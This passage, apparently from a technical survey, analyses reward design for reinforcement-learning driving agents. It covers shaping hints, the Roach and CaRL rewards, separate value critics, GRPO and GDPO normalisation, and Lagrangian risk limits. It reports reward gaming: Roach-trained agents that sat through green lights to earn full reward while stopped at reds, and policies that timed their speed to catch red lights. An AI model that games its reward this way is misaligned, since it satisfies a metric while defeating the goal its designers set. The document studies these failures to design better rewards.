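Most of the hints that designers use for safety don't have the required form:

| Hint | Leaves the best policy unchanged? | Reason |
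|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each step with a short gap or low time-to-collision | No | Opening the gap doesn't return the points |
| Abouelazm and colleagues' risk score | No | The loss grows with the time spent near danger |
| Penalty for changing lanes | No | Moving out and back loses points twice |
| Bonus for each step without a collision | Only if drives never end | Longer drives collect more |
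| Loss for closing a gap, balanced by a gain for opening it | Yes, with the discounting above and a potential of zero at the end | The two cancel |

A hint that fails the test isn't necessarily wrong. A near miss frightens people even if nobody is hurt, so a designer can defend penalizing it as a bad outcome in itself. But the designer then has to justify the weight of that penalty in the same way as the weight of a crash. Otherwise the hint may discourage good driving. Li and colleagues warn that hints for staying near the lane centre, combined with safety rewards, can leave an agent stuck behind a slow car.

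*DriveVLM-RL* proves that each update improves the policy under its shaped reward, but this doesn't establish that the policy improves under the original objective. The paper mentions that the hint depends only on the state, but so does a penalty for each step at a short gap, and that penalty can change which policy is best.

### The Roach reward and the green light

One of the most widely copied driving rewards relies almost entirely on hints. It comes from *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), which introduced a CARLA agent called Roach. At each step, the reward adds these parts:

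- **Speed:** 1 − |speed − desired speed|/6, with speeds in metres per second.
- **Position:** −0.5 for each metre from the centre of the planned route.
- **Direction:** −1 for each radian between the car's heading and the route's.
- **Steering:** −0.1 if the steering changed noticeably since the last step.

A collision, a red-light violation or a missed stop sign ends the drive and subtracts 1 point plus the speed in m/s. At the top speed of 6 m/s, the agent loses 7 points, as much as it earns in seven steps of perfect driving.

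Hand-written rules set the desired speed, which is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls towards zero as the car approaches an obstacle. This gives the agent immediate feedback on its speed, but the agent also learns any errors in the rules. Roach slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring motorway lanes because the rules had treated them as obstacles. It also tended to collide after right turns, where the detector's 40-degree field of view missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right.

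*CaRL* reports another problem from retraining Roach. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward with no risk of a crash. CARLA's lights are red for long periods and green for short ones. If a light were red 80% of the time, a car that never moved would earn an average of 0.8 points per step. Some agents learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red.

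Many of these agents later learned to drive on, which suggests that the learner had been stuck and that driving scored higher. But the trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. The researchers suspect that it changed speed to catch the next red light. If so, this behavior is a specification failure, and more training would not remove it.

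### Paying only for progress

The replacement reward in *CaRL* pays for one thing, the percentage of the route completed:

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route completed during the step, so a full route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 when the agent obeys the corresponding rule and lower when it doesn't. For example, driving in an oncoming lane gives a factor of 0, and speeding gradually lowers its factor from 1, reaching 0 at 8 km/h over the limit. Any major violation, such as a collision, leaving the road or running a red light, ends the drive. T is 1 point for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

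The time-to-collision factor works as a long-lasting hint. If a one-second forecast predicts a collision, the agent earns half as much for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. On a 1 km training route at 30 km/h, it loses about 21 points this way, compared with a terminal penalty of 1 for an actual crash. A crash also forfeits the reward from the rest of the route, so the two aren't directly comparable, but near misses clearly reduce the reward by a large amount.

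To compare the two rewards, the researchers trained agents with the same algorithm and varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the learner averages for each update. The scores are Driving Scores on 36 routes, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Progress with penalty factors | 21 | 38 |

With small batches the hints helped, which is consistent with the idea that they make credit assignment easier. With larger batches, agents trained on the Roach reward got stuck not driving at all on many routes. Early in training, an agent loses points for position and direction as soon as it moves, but loses none if it stays parked in the middle of its lane. Larger batches make updates less noisy, and the researchers hypothesize that the noise had been helping agents get unstuck.

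Larger batches made it possible to spread training over many simulators. An agent trained for 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384 and the progress reward reached a Driving Score of 64. A similar agent trained on 10 million steps scored 31, Roach with its original training settings scored 22, and the best hand-written driving program scored 73. The 300-million-step agent's collision rate with vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach.

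This is good evidence that a large project can omit most hints, but it doesn't show that sums of many terms fail at scale. GIGAFLOW's policy learned from a summed reward, although it used about a thousand times as many steps as the largest *CaRL* run. Nobody has reported training a policy with the Roach reward for 300 million steps. *CaRL* cautions that its algorithm adds up rewards over long stretches, and that methods relying on one-step value estimates may have more trouble with so few hints.

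### What an ended drive costs

Both rewards end the drive at a collision. There is no next state after a crash, so the temporal-difference error is −T − V(s), and the agent loses the terminal penalty T plus everything it expected to earn from then on. Early in training, V(s) is close to zero and a crash loses little, but the loss grows as the agent learns to drive. Ending the drive therefore makes the crash penalty rise without a schedule, though the penalty can't exceed the value of the rest of the trip by more than T.

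The figures below are for the progress reward on a 1 km route driven at a steady 30 km/h, with ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, as in the *CaRL* training.

| Route completed at the crash | Future points lost, undiscounted | Future points lost, discounted | Discounted loss including T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

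If a risky manoeuvre earns a preference bonus of 0.1 points, as much as one metre of progress, the bonus outweighs a crash risk of up to 1.1% (0.1/9.3) halfway along the route and up to 5.1% ten metres from the destination. Raising T to 100 would make the loss from a crash nearly the same everywhere, between 101 and 108 points. *CaRL* kept T small so that an agent early in training would not lose points for trying to drive, but a designer could raise it once the agent drives well.

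A passenger's setting can also raise or lower the loss, depending on how the designer writes it into the reward. The agent in this example earns 0.083 points per step. A bonus of 0.04 for every step at the preferred speed raises the halfway loss from 9.3 to 13.3 points. A time penalty of 0.04 per step, which also encourages the agent to hurry, lowers it to 5.3. If the time penalty exceeds what the agent earns per step, the agent scores higher by ending the drive early, as on the blocked road.

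Driving experiments support this account. The agent in *DriveVLM-RL* learned to drive safely with a collision penalty of zero, as long as it received no reward after a collision. Its dense reward was between 0 and 1 at every step, so it always lost future reward by crashing.

The opposite happened when the *CaRL* researchers moved to nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. Each scene there lasts 15 seconds, and an agent that finishes its route early receives no further reward. Their agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. The researchers solved this by adding a bonus of 0.4 points for every step the agent survived, so that 60 of the 100 available points came from survival and 40 from the original reward.

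### Adding a preference or multiplying it by safety

A designer who adds a passenger's preference to a reward like this has to decide whether the safety factor applies to that preference. Suppose each step earns 1 point for progress, and following closely earns a preference bonus u. The safety term is either a penalty d, which is subtracted, or a multiplier S between 0 and 1.

| Reward for following closely | Beats a safe gap when | With d = 0.5 or S = 0.5 |
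|---|---|---|
| 1 + u − d | u > d | u > 0.5 |
| S + u (factor applies to progress only) | u > 1 − S | u > 0.5 |
| (1 + u) × S (factor applies to both) | u > 1/S − 1 | u > 1 |

If the safety factor S also multiplies the preference bonus, a risky gap needs a larger bonus to earn more reward than a safe one, and at S = 0 no bonus is large enough. If the largest bonus a passenger can select is 3, any factor below 1/4 gives the safe gap the higher reward at every setting. If the bonus stays outside the product, the agent can collect it even when the safety factor is zero.

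Multiplication has its own weaknesses. A factor of zero removes all feedback, so the agent can't tell a slightly dangerous action from a terrible one. *CaRL* therefore keeps a factor above zero if beginners can't avoid breaking its rule. Safety factors must also never multiply a negative total. If discomfort has brought a step's reward down to −0.4, a safety factor of 0.5 raises it to −0.2, and the agent gains by being unsafe. Finally, a factor doesn't cover danger that its formula can't detect, such as a child behind a parked van.

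Adding safety scores to the reward sometimes works better. For nuPlan, the researchers also trained a version that added time-to-collision, speed-limit and comfort scores to progress, using the benchmark's weights. The benchmark score rose from 90.6 to 93.1 in reactive traffic, though this version also had twice as much training. The same reward did worse in CARLA, because a parked car gets full marks for everything except progress, which gives it 11/16 of the total reward. In nuPlan the car starts at the recorded human driver's speed, so it can't avoid driving.

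In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) multiply each comfort score by the scores for safety and for reaching the target, so comfort adds nothing once the car has hit a wall. They add up the results to get a potential, and the only other reward is 1 point for reaching the target. They report more comfortable driving than with other methods and ran the trained policies on small race cars.

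If the guarantee holds, this design is unsuitable for a passenger's preference, because the best policy is the one that reaches the target most reliably, regardless of driving style. But the potential as defined is above zero at the target, so it fails Grześ's condition, and comfort at the moment of arrival does affect which policy is best. A preference that should affect the trained driver belongs in the reward itself.

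Multiplication also makes credit harder to divide. In a sum, each term contributes its own value. If a step worth 100 points is multiplied by two safety factors of 0.5, the agent receives 25. The 75 lost points have no unique division between the factors, because whichever one the designer applies first removes 50 and the other removes 25.

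## Keeping separate value estimates for safety and preference

In reward decomposition, the learner keeps a separate value estimate for each objective, trains each on its own reward, and adds them only to choose an action. A designer can then see how much of a total such as the earlier +0.39 comes from safety and how much from preference.

### The update rule and its catch

Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the return expected from reward term i alone. After a step that earns rᵢ on that term and leads to state s′, the learner updates every estimate by the same rule:

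Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest weighted total in s′, and every estimate uses it. Multiplying each update by its weight wᵢ and adding the results gives the ordinary Q-learning update for the summed reward, so the weighted estimates keep adding up to the estimate a single learner would have.

The sum can overstate the state's value if each estimate uses its own best next action instead. In the earlier example, following closely scores 2 for preference and −5 for safety, while keeping a safe gap scores 0 for both. Adding the best preference score to the best safety score makes the state appear to be worth 2, although the best the car can achieve is 0.

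This error can only make a state look better than it is, because the sum of the parts' best values is never lower than the best total. A safety estimate with this error understates danger because it measures the risk that remains if the car drives as safely as possible from now on. The designer needs to know how much risk the car will take at this passenger's settings. Methods that evaluate the current policy, such as proximal policy optimisation, avoid the problem because all their estimates describe that same policy.

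Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues popularised the idea in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which split the score of the video game Ms. Pac-Man among many small value estimates. They mostly accepted that the estimates could assume different next actions, because the separate problems were easier to learn. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used the same next action for every estimate, so that the estimates added up to the total value and could explain the agent's choices.

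If a learner stores its estimates in a table and uses one learning rate, keeping separate estimates for safety and preference doesn't change its decisions, because they add up to the same total as a single combined estimate. Crashes also remain just as rare. In the tailgating example, all the noise was in the safety part, so the learner still needs about 11,100 trips to rank the two actions.

Any improvement has to come from how neural networks learn. A network that estimates the sum must fit rare penalties in the thousands and everyday rewards near 1 with the same output, while separate networks can each use a scale that suits their own rewards. The safety network can also have a higher discount factor, so that a delayed crash counts for more. But using two discount factors changes which drives score highest, so the designer would have to recalculate the indifference point.

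### A driving agent with two critics

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving*, trained agents on a simulated three-lane motorway, using two separate networks, called critics, to estimate value. The safety critic learns from a penalty of 10 for a collision or leaving the road, and a reward of up to 0.5 per step for a long time-to-collision. The other critic learns from speed, smoothness and how little the agent disturbs the cars around it. The agent weights safety at 0.4 and the rest at 0.6.

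The full system has six critics per objective and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. Jin and colleagues also tested a simpler version with one critic per objective and another with a single critic for everything, and comparing these two isolates the effect of the separation:

| Test traffic | Critics | Collision rate | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | One | 0.08% | 10.36 |
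| Simulated | Two | 0.03% | 10.63 |
| Recorded | One | 0.04% | 13.49 |
| Recorded | Two | 0.01% | 14.71 |

The collision rate fell by more than half in both kinds of traffic, and the car also drove faster. Since the rewards were the same, this suggests that the single critic was assigning credit incorrectly. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of crashes, which is unclear. Each test had 200 drives, and one crash in 200 would already be 0.5%, so the rates must use another unit, perhaps time steps.

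The training method also has the problem described above. Each critic's main target uses the best next action for its own objective. A second target, with a weight of 0.2 out of 1, pulls the weighted total towards the value of the best joint action. The two estimates are therefore a compromise between these targets and may not add up to the agent's true expected return.

Low collision rates don't require separate critics. In simulated traffic, an agent that controlled steering and acceleration directly and learned from a single summed reward had a collision rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.04% for the full two-objective system. However, it mostly followed other cars and averaged 6.95 m/s, while the two-objective system averaged 10.87 m/s. In another driving test, averaging separate value estimates also did worse than using a single sum.

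### Why did it overtake?

With separate estimates, a designer can answer this question by subtracting the values of the action not taken from those of the action taken. Suppose the hurried passenger's car has pulled out, and its estimates, already multiplied by their weights, were as follows:

| Objective | Keep the gap | Overtake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.2 | 1.7 | +0.5 |
| Preference | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
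| Comfort | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Safety | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

The car overtook because the gains in progress and preference together outweighed the losses in comfort and safety. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such explanations to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages here add up to 0.8, and neither progress nor preference outweighs that alone, so the explanation needs both.

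The table also shows that the car chose to overtake because of the passenger's setting. Without the preference term, overtaking would have scored 0.3 less than keeping the gap. The car overtakes whenever the preference weight is above 43% of its present value (0.3/0.7). This threshold is approximate because the estimates come from driving at the present setting, and a calmer setting would also change what the car does after pulling out.

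A designer can convert the safety difference into a crash risk and check it with staged tests. If the crash penalty is 1,000 and the safety term contains nothing else, a difference of −0.6 means six extra crashes per 10,000 such overtakes, ignoring discounting. If the tests confirm that figure and people consider the risk too high, the reward is wrong. If the tests show one extra crash per 100 overtakes, the difference should have been −10, and the learner has failed to trace the penalty to the overtake. A designer who saw only the total, +0.4, could not tell these cases apart.

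The differences describe objectives, not objects on the road, so they can't show whether the agent took the oncoming van into account. Some driving models explain themselves in words, but their explanations may not show this either. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested models that watch accident videos, reason about what would have prevented the accident, and then choose to stop, slow down or keep going. Hiding the object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one. The reasoning mainly made the models more cautious. A list of value differences explains less than verbal reasoning, but the agent used those numbers to choose.

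### Scoring trial drives against each other

Many recent driving models have no value function to split because they are fine-tuned with GRPO, which instead compares several attempts from the same starting point. *RAF-VLA* (2026) describes GRPO as the standard way to fine-tune models that turn images and language into driving, and *Drive My Way* also uses it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, traces such methods to language models and cautions that they don't transfer directly, because good driving requires trading off several qualities over a long period.

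One of these models, *RAF-VLA*, trains on the NAVSIM score instead of a sum. NAVSIM is a benchmark that rates planned paths in recorded scenes. Its score is an average of progress, time-to-collision and comfort, multiplied by factors for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. As *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) points out, high progress can't compensate for a safety factor near zero. But time-to-collision is part of the average, so extra progress can still make up for a near miss.

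Where the reward is a sum, GRPO has the weakness described earlier: only each drive's total counts. GDPO, the alternative from Liu and colleagues, first computes an advantage for each reward k:

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ)/group standard deviation of rₖ

It then takes their weighted sum, A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ, and rescales it across the whole training batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. In the earlier example with two responses, totals of (0, 2) now give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, twice those for (0, 1).

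### What GDPO improved in language models

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks where a language model had to meet several requirements at once. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, an answer counted as too long if it exceeded 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

| Task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Correct | 30.2% | 32.8% |
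| | Right format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Correct | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7-billion-parameter model | Correct | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Programming contests, 7-billion-parameter model | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Programs that failed to run | 3.9% | 2.5% |

GDPO did better on most measures, but on an easier set of mathematics problems the larger model was 0.2 points more accurate with GRPO. GDPO's advantage on AIME is also partly due to losing less accuracy than GRPO during training. Before this training, the small model got 29.8% right but exceeded the length limit 91.5% of the time. GDPO shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO lowered accuracy by nearly seven points.

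Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. On the tool task, the resulting model was correct 29.3% of the time but never produced the right format, so removing the division doesn't guarantee that the model learns every objective.

Another of their experiments is relevant to designers who plan to protect safety by giving it a large weight. With either method, halving the weight on the easier objective, keeping answers short, hardly changed how often the larger model's AIME answers were too long. The weight had a clear effect only when it was cut to a quarter of its original value.

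Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training, although 12.3% of its answers were now too long. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers reached 29.2%.

Some driving models use a similar rule. *CARE-Drive* (2026) gives a progress bonus only to planned paths that pass checks for collisions, staying on the road, time-to-collision and comfort. *RefineDrive* (2026) rewards progress only after a path has passed its safety checks, and also scores how close each path came to failing, so the learner can still compare unsafe paths. A designer could treat a passenger's preference the same way.

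### Two groups of four drives

A small example shows how separate normalisation divides credit when the weights are equal. Each drive is a pair (safe, preferred), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first group contains one safe and preferred drive, one safe slow drive, and two fast unsafe drives. The second contains two safe slow drives and one fast unsafe drive.

| Drive | GRPO | Separate, first group | Separate, second group |
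|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and preferred (1, 1) | +1.73 | +1.58 | +1.58 |
| Safe but slow (1, 0) | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.42 |
| Fast but unsafe (0, 1) | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.73 |

GRPO gives the safe slow drive and the unsafe fast one the same advantage in both groups, because each has a total reward of 1. Separate normalisation gives them different advantages, but in the first group it ranks the unsafe drives higher. The learner becomes less likely to repeat either kind of drive, especially the safe one.

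The reason lies in the standard deviation. If a share p of the drives in a group passes a test, normalisation puts passing and failing drives

1/√(p(1 − p))

apart. The distance is 2.00 when half the drives pass and 2.31 when three quarters do. In the first group, half the drives were safe and three quarters were preferred, so preference counted for more. In the second, the shares were the other way round, and safety counted for more.

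The reward whose pass rate is further from one half counts for more, even if its successes are more common. In the first group, for example, safety counted for less although safe drives were rarer. The effect of two nominally equal weights therefore changes from group to group, depending on which drives the policy happens to produce.

### When the crash is rare

A single crash in a large group has a strong effect under this formula. In a group of sixteen drives with one crash, the safe and unsafe drives are 4.13 apart. A group without a crash still gives no safety signal.

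In the earlier example of four trial drives with a 1% crash risk, close following still comes out ahead, with an average advantage of +0.97 from GRPO and +0.99 from separate normalisation with equal weights. (GRPO's figure was +0.84 before because the standard deviations there divided by one less than the number of drives.)

Separate normalisation fails here because dividing the safety reward by its own standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. A crash penalty of 5,000 produces the same safety advantage as a penalty of 5, so the designer has to restore the importance of safety through the weight applied after normalisation. In this example, the weight on safety must be about 87 times the weight on preference before the learner prefers the safe gap. At a crash risk of 1 in 1,000, it must be about 870 times. An indifference point calculated from the raw rewards no longer applies,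 and the designer has to recheck the weights against the normalised rewards.

### Separate normalisation in driving models

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPO for still combining the rewards into a single objective, and in *HAD* they keep the rewards more separate. Their planner picks two promising manoeuvres, generates 25 variants of each, and has a separate output for each driving metric. During training, they normalise every metric within each set of 25.

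Compared with training on one combined score, this raised the overall score on the newer version of NAVSIM from 87.8 to 88.6. Both safety scores rose slightly, from 97.9 to 98.2 for collisions and from 96.7 to 97.3 for staying on the road, while progress fell from 88.1 to 87.4. Yao and colleagues changed the outputs and the normalisation together and do not report how much results vary between training runs, so differences this small are weak evidence for either change.

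Oh and Lee used GDPO on one of their models. Without the added reasoning, the GDPO version chose correctly in 13.4% of the scenes that called for stopping, and the GRPO version in 17.9%. With the reasoning, the GDPO version chose correctly in 44.4% and the GRPO version in 41.9%. The experiment wasn't designed to compare the two methods and didn't include passenger preference, but its results don't suggest that separate normalisation makes a model reliably more cautious.

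### An unsafe drive can still come out ahead

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, train language models to talk with simulated dementia patients and complete a care task without distressing or endangering them. They object that GDPO treats safety as one reward among several, so an unsafe conversation can still get a positive total if its other scores are high enough.

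Suppose one of four drives is fast but unsafe, one is safe but slow, and two are both slow and unsafe. Normalising the preference and safety scores separately, then adding them, gives the first two drives +1.15 each, so training reinforces the unsafe drive as strongly as the safe one. The separate scores show that the fast drive failed on safety, but adding them lets preference compensate for that failure, just as in a summed reward.

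Song and colleagues replace the whole advantage of an unsafe conversation with a fixed −16, whatever its other scores. In their tests, serious safety violations occurred in 11.5% of conversations with GRPO, 7.6% with GDPO and 2.8% with GDPO plus this veto. The veto alone lowered the quality of care slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. Combined with feedback on every turn of the conversation and a ranking method that handles ties better, it reduced violations to 2.1% and raised quality to 0.82. *OWMDrive* (2026) applies a similar rule to driving by giving a fixed negative advantage to any planned path that collides or leaves the road, and an advantage of at least zero to every other path.

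Song and colleagues call their veto a hard constraint. It is one for a single conversation, but not for a habit that only sometimes ends badly. In the tailgating example with a 1% crash risk, 99 out of 100 close-following drives would get +1 for preference and one would get −16. The average is +0.83, compared with −1 for keeping a safe gap, so the learner would still follow closely. The fixed penalty would have to be about 200 for the learner to prefer the safe gap.

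The veto works better in the care setting because a language-model judge flags unsafe behaviour in the conversation whether or not it leads to harm. The driving equivalent is to flag the short gap itself, as *RefineDrive* does by including time-to-collision among its safety checks. Every drive with a gap below a set limit would then get −16, and the learner would gain nothing by tailgating. The designer must still choose that limit, which no method of dividing the credit can determine.

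## Setting a limit on risk and maximising preference within it

Instead of choosing a crash penalty and accepting whatever crash rate follows, a designer can choose the crash rate and let training find the penalty. The framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a reward r for progress, comfort and preference, and a separate cost c for danger. The task is to

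maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of a trip and d is the limit. If a crash costs 1 and ends the trip, and nothing else costs anything, J_C is simply the crash rate per trip.

In the tailgating example, following closely earned 2 preference points and caused a crash once in 1,000 trips. Suppose the limit is one crash in 5,000 trips, or d = 0.0002. The best policy then follows closely on 20% of trips, because 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. If a keener passenger's preference is worth 4 points, the best policy is the same. With a fixed crash penalty of 3,000 instead of a limit, raising the preference from 2 points to 4 would switch the agent from never following closely to always doing so. The main advantage of a limit is that the amount of risk allowed doesn't depend on how strong the preference is.

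Whenever more risk would satisfy the user's preferences better, the best policy takes as much risk as the limit allows. The designer therefore has to set the limit at a crash rate that would be acceptable in practice, not at an upper bound that the car is expected to stay well below.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual training method turns the limit into a penalty by means of the Lagrangian:

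L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative, and each unit of cost lowers L by λ. Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it. Multiplying out gives L = J_R − λJ_C + λd. The term λd doesn't depend on the policy, so at any given λ, training the policy maximises J_R − λJ_C, exactly as if the reward at each step were r − λc. This is again a weighted sum, with λ as the safety weight.

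The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so the update that lowers L is

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it stays below the limit.

Suppose λ is 1,000, α is 100,000 and the agent follows closely on every trip. A batch of 10,000 trips contains 10 crashes, so the new multiplier is 1,000 + 100,000 × (0.001 − 0.0002) = 1,080. A batch without crashes would have lowered it to 980. If the agent keeps tailgating, the multiplier passes 2,000 after 13 updates, and keeping a safe gap then scores higher. A designer could have calculated this threshold by hand, but in real traffic nobody knows the numbers needed to do so.

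*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that the Lagrangian problem has the same best value as the original one under a regularity condition, which roughly means that some policy must stay strictly within the limit. If no policy can, the adjustable weight λ keeps rising and preference eventually stops mattering.

### What a separate cost estimate adds

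*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the common design, in which one network estimates the return and another estimates the future cost. Each gives an advantage, and the policy update uses

A = A_R − λA_C

where A_C is how much more cost an action brings than the policy's average action in that state.

Separate estimates of r and c matter more here than with fixed weights because λ keeps changing. A single estimate of r − λc goes out of date whenever λ is updated, even if the driving stays the same. With two estimates, only the λ used to combine them changes. If each crash adds 1 to c, the estimate of c is also a crash rate that a designer can compare directly with staged tests.

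Crashes are rare even for an agent that tailgates on every trip. It has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without one, and when it does, the multiplier falls even though the true crash rate is five times the limit. Discounting can also weaken the limit. If the designer discounts cost as well as reward, with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds into a trip counts as only 5% of a crash.

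### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the tailgating example, the agent's best policy is to always tailgate when the multiplier λ is below 2,000 and never to tailgate when it is above. If the policy adapts fully between updates, each update with tailgating raises λ by 80 and each one without it lowers λ by 20. λ then oscillates around 2,000, and the agent tailgates during one fifth of the updates.

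The crash rate averaged over training equals the limit. But at any moment the agent either always tailgates, and crashes at five times the limit, or never tailgates. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary point has a one in five chance of saving the version that always tailgates.

Real policies also respond slowly, so λ overshoots while the agent is still learning to react. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) warn of such oscillations in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, particularly with badly chosen learning rates. The multiplier can also change slowly. Theirs starts at 1 with a step size of 0.0001. If the average cost were 0.44 and the limit 0.01, one update would add 0.000043, and the agent would keep breaking the limit during the roughly 23,000 updates needed for the multiplier to reach 2.

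Several remedies reduce the swings:

- **A slower multiplier.** The policy has time to respond before the price changes again, but early violations last longer.
- **Damping.** The basic rule adds up past violations. An extra term for the current violation makes the penalty rise at once and relax as soon as the violation ends.
- **A curved penalty.** An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, so the best response changes gradually instead of flipping.
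- **Weights that sum to one.** Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, scale the reward weight and all the multipliers this way, so that one limit can dominate the update without its weight growing indefinitely.

None of these prevents violations during training, since the multiplier rises only after the agent has broken the limit. Designers can train in a simulator, start with a high multiplier or use a stricter limit in training than on the road. They should also test the policy they intend to release, because the final policy can break the limit even if the average over training meets it.

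### The averaging trap

Suppose 90% of users choose calm settings and crash at 0.005 per trip, while 10% choose "hurry" and crash at 0.055. The average is

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.010

A limit of 0.010 is met, yet the hurried users crash at 5.5 times that rate, and their trips account for 55% of all crashes. (These rates are far too high for a real car, but the arithmetic is the same for small ones.)

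The optimiser produces this result because a single limit applies the same penalty λ to risk in every setting, so the settings that gain the most preference per crash take the largest share of the risk. Driving cautiously for calm users lets the policy drive faster for hurried users while keeping the average within the limit. The average also depends on the mix of users. If the share of hurried trips doubles to 20% during a holiday, the crash rate rises to 0.015 without any change in the policy.

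The direct remedy is to give each setting its own limit and multiplier. The multiplier for "hurry" then rises until the crash rate on hurried trips is also no more than 0.010. This takes more data because every setting needs enough crashes, but the designer can sample all settings equally often in training, regardless of which ones customers choose later.

Another proposal is to limit the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst share of trips, for instance the worst 10%. Li, Yuan and colleagues suggest it for future work on reducing collisions. It sounds like an answer to the averaging trap, but it doesn't help if a crash simply costs 1:

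| Measure | Calm users at 0.005, hurried users at 0.055 | All users at 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all trips | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Average over the worst 10% of trips | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest rate for any setting | 0.055 | 0.010 |

In both cases, 1% of trips end in a crash. These trips all fall within the worst 10% of trips, so the average over that 10% is 0.10 regardless of who was in the car.

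A worst-outcome limit is useful when crashes differ in severity. Suppose a scrape carries a penalty of 1 and a severe crash a penalty of 100. One policy causes a scrape on 1% of trips, and another causes a severe crash on 0.01%. Both have an average penalty of 0.01 per trip. Over the worst 0.1% of trips, the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 10, so tightening a limit on this measure rules out the second policy first. A careful designer might use both remedies, with a worst-outcome limit inside each setting.

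Averaging can also hide danger within one setting. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a constrained process limits the total cost of a trajectory but doesn't guarantee safety in every state. A car could drive badly at junctions and still meet its limit by driving very safely on motorways.

One response is a multiplier λ(s) that depends on the state. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives the formula. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) learns such a multiplier for driving and treats its size as a sign of how safe the state is. If the state includes the passenger's slider position, each position can have its own multiplier. But the network then has to learn the multiplier separately for many situations, which is hardly possible from crashes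 alone. It needs a training signal that occurs more often, such as a low time-to-collision.

### Limits in merging experiments

He and Lv (2023), in *Toward personalized decision making for autonomous vehicles*, trained one model to serve every possible user preference and tested it on joining a motorway from a slip road. Their constraint keeps the driving in line with the user's stated preference rather than capping crashes, so a "constrained" method for personalised driving doesn't necessarily limit risk.

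The merging system that Li, Yuan and colleagues introduced does limit a safety cost. *Adaptive Constraint Regulation for Human Preference-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning of On-Ramp Merging* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, developed by several of the same people. The agent chooses twice a second whether to steer left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The safety cost is 2 for a collision, 0.3 for a vehicle occupying the target lane and 0.2 for failing to merge.

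A table of rules sets the limit, between 0 and 0.1, from the passenger's risk preference and the traffic density. Aggressive passengers get a higher limit, and dense traffic lowers it. A passenger at 45% on the risk scale in light traffic gets a limit of 0.0595. If only collisions counted towards the limit and there were no discounting, that would allow one crash in 34 merges, and the top of the range would allow one in 20.

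The measured crash rates were much lower. The researchers tested each agent on 400 drives at each of three traffic densities, and some versions also had a filter that replaced dangerous actions. The crash counts below follow from the rounded rates they published:

| Agent | Crashes in dense, medium and light traffic | Average cost, dense | Merging time, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4, 3, 2 | 0.44 | 11.59 s |
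| Limit | 1, 2, 2 | 0.23 | 12.08 s |
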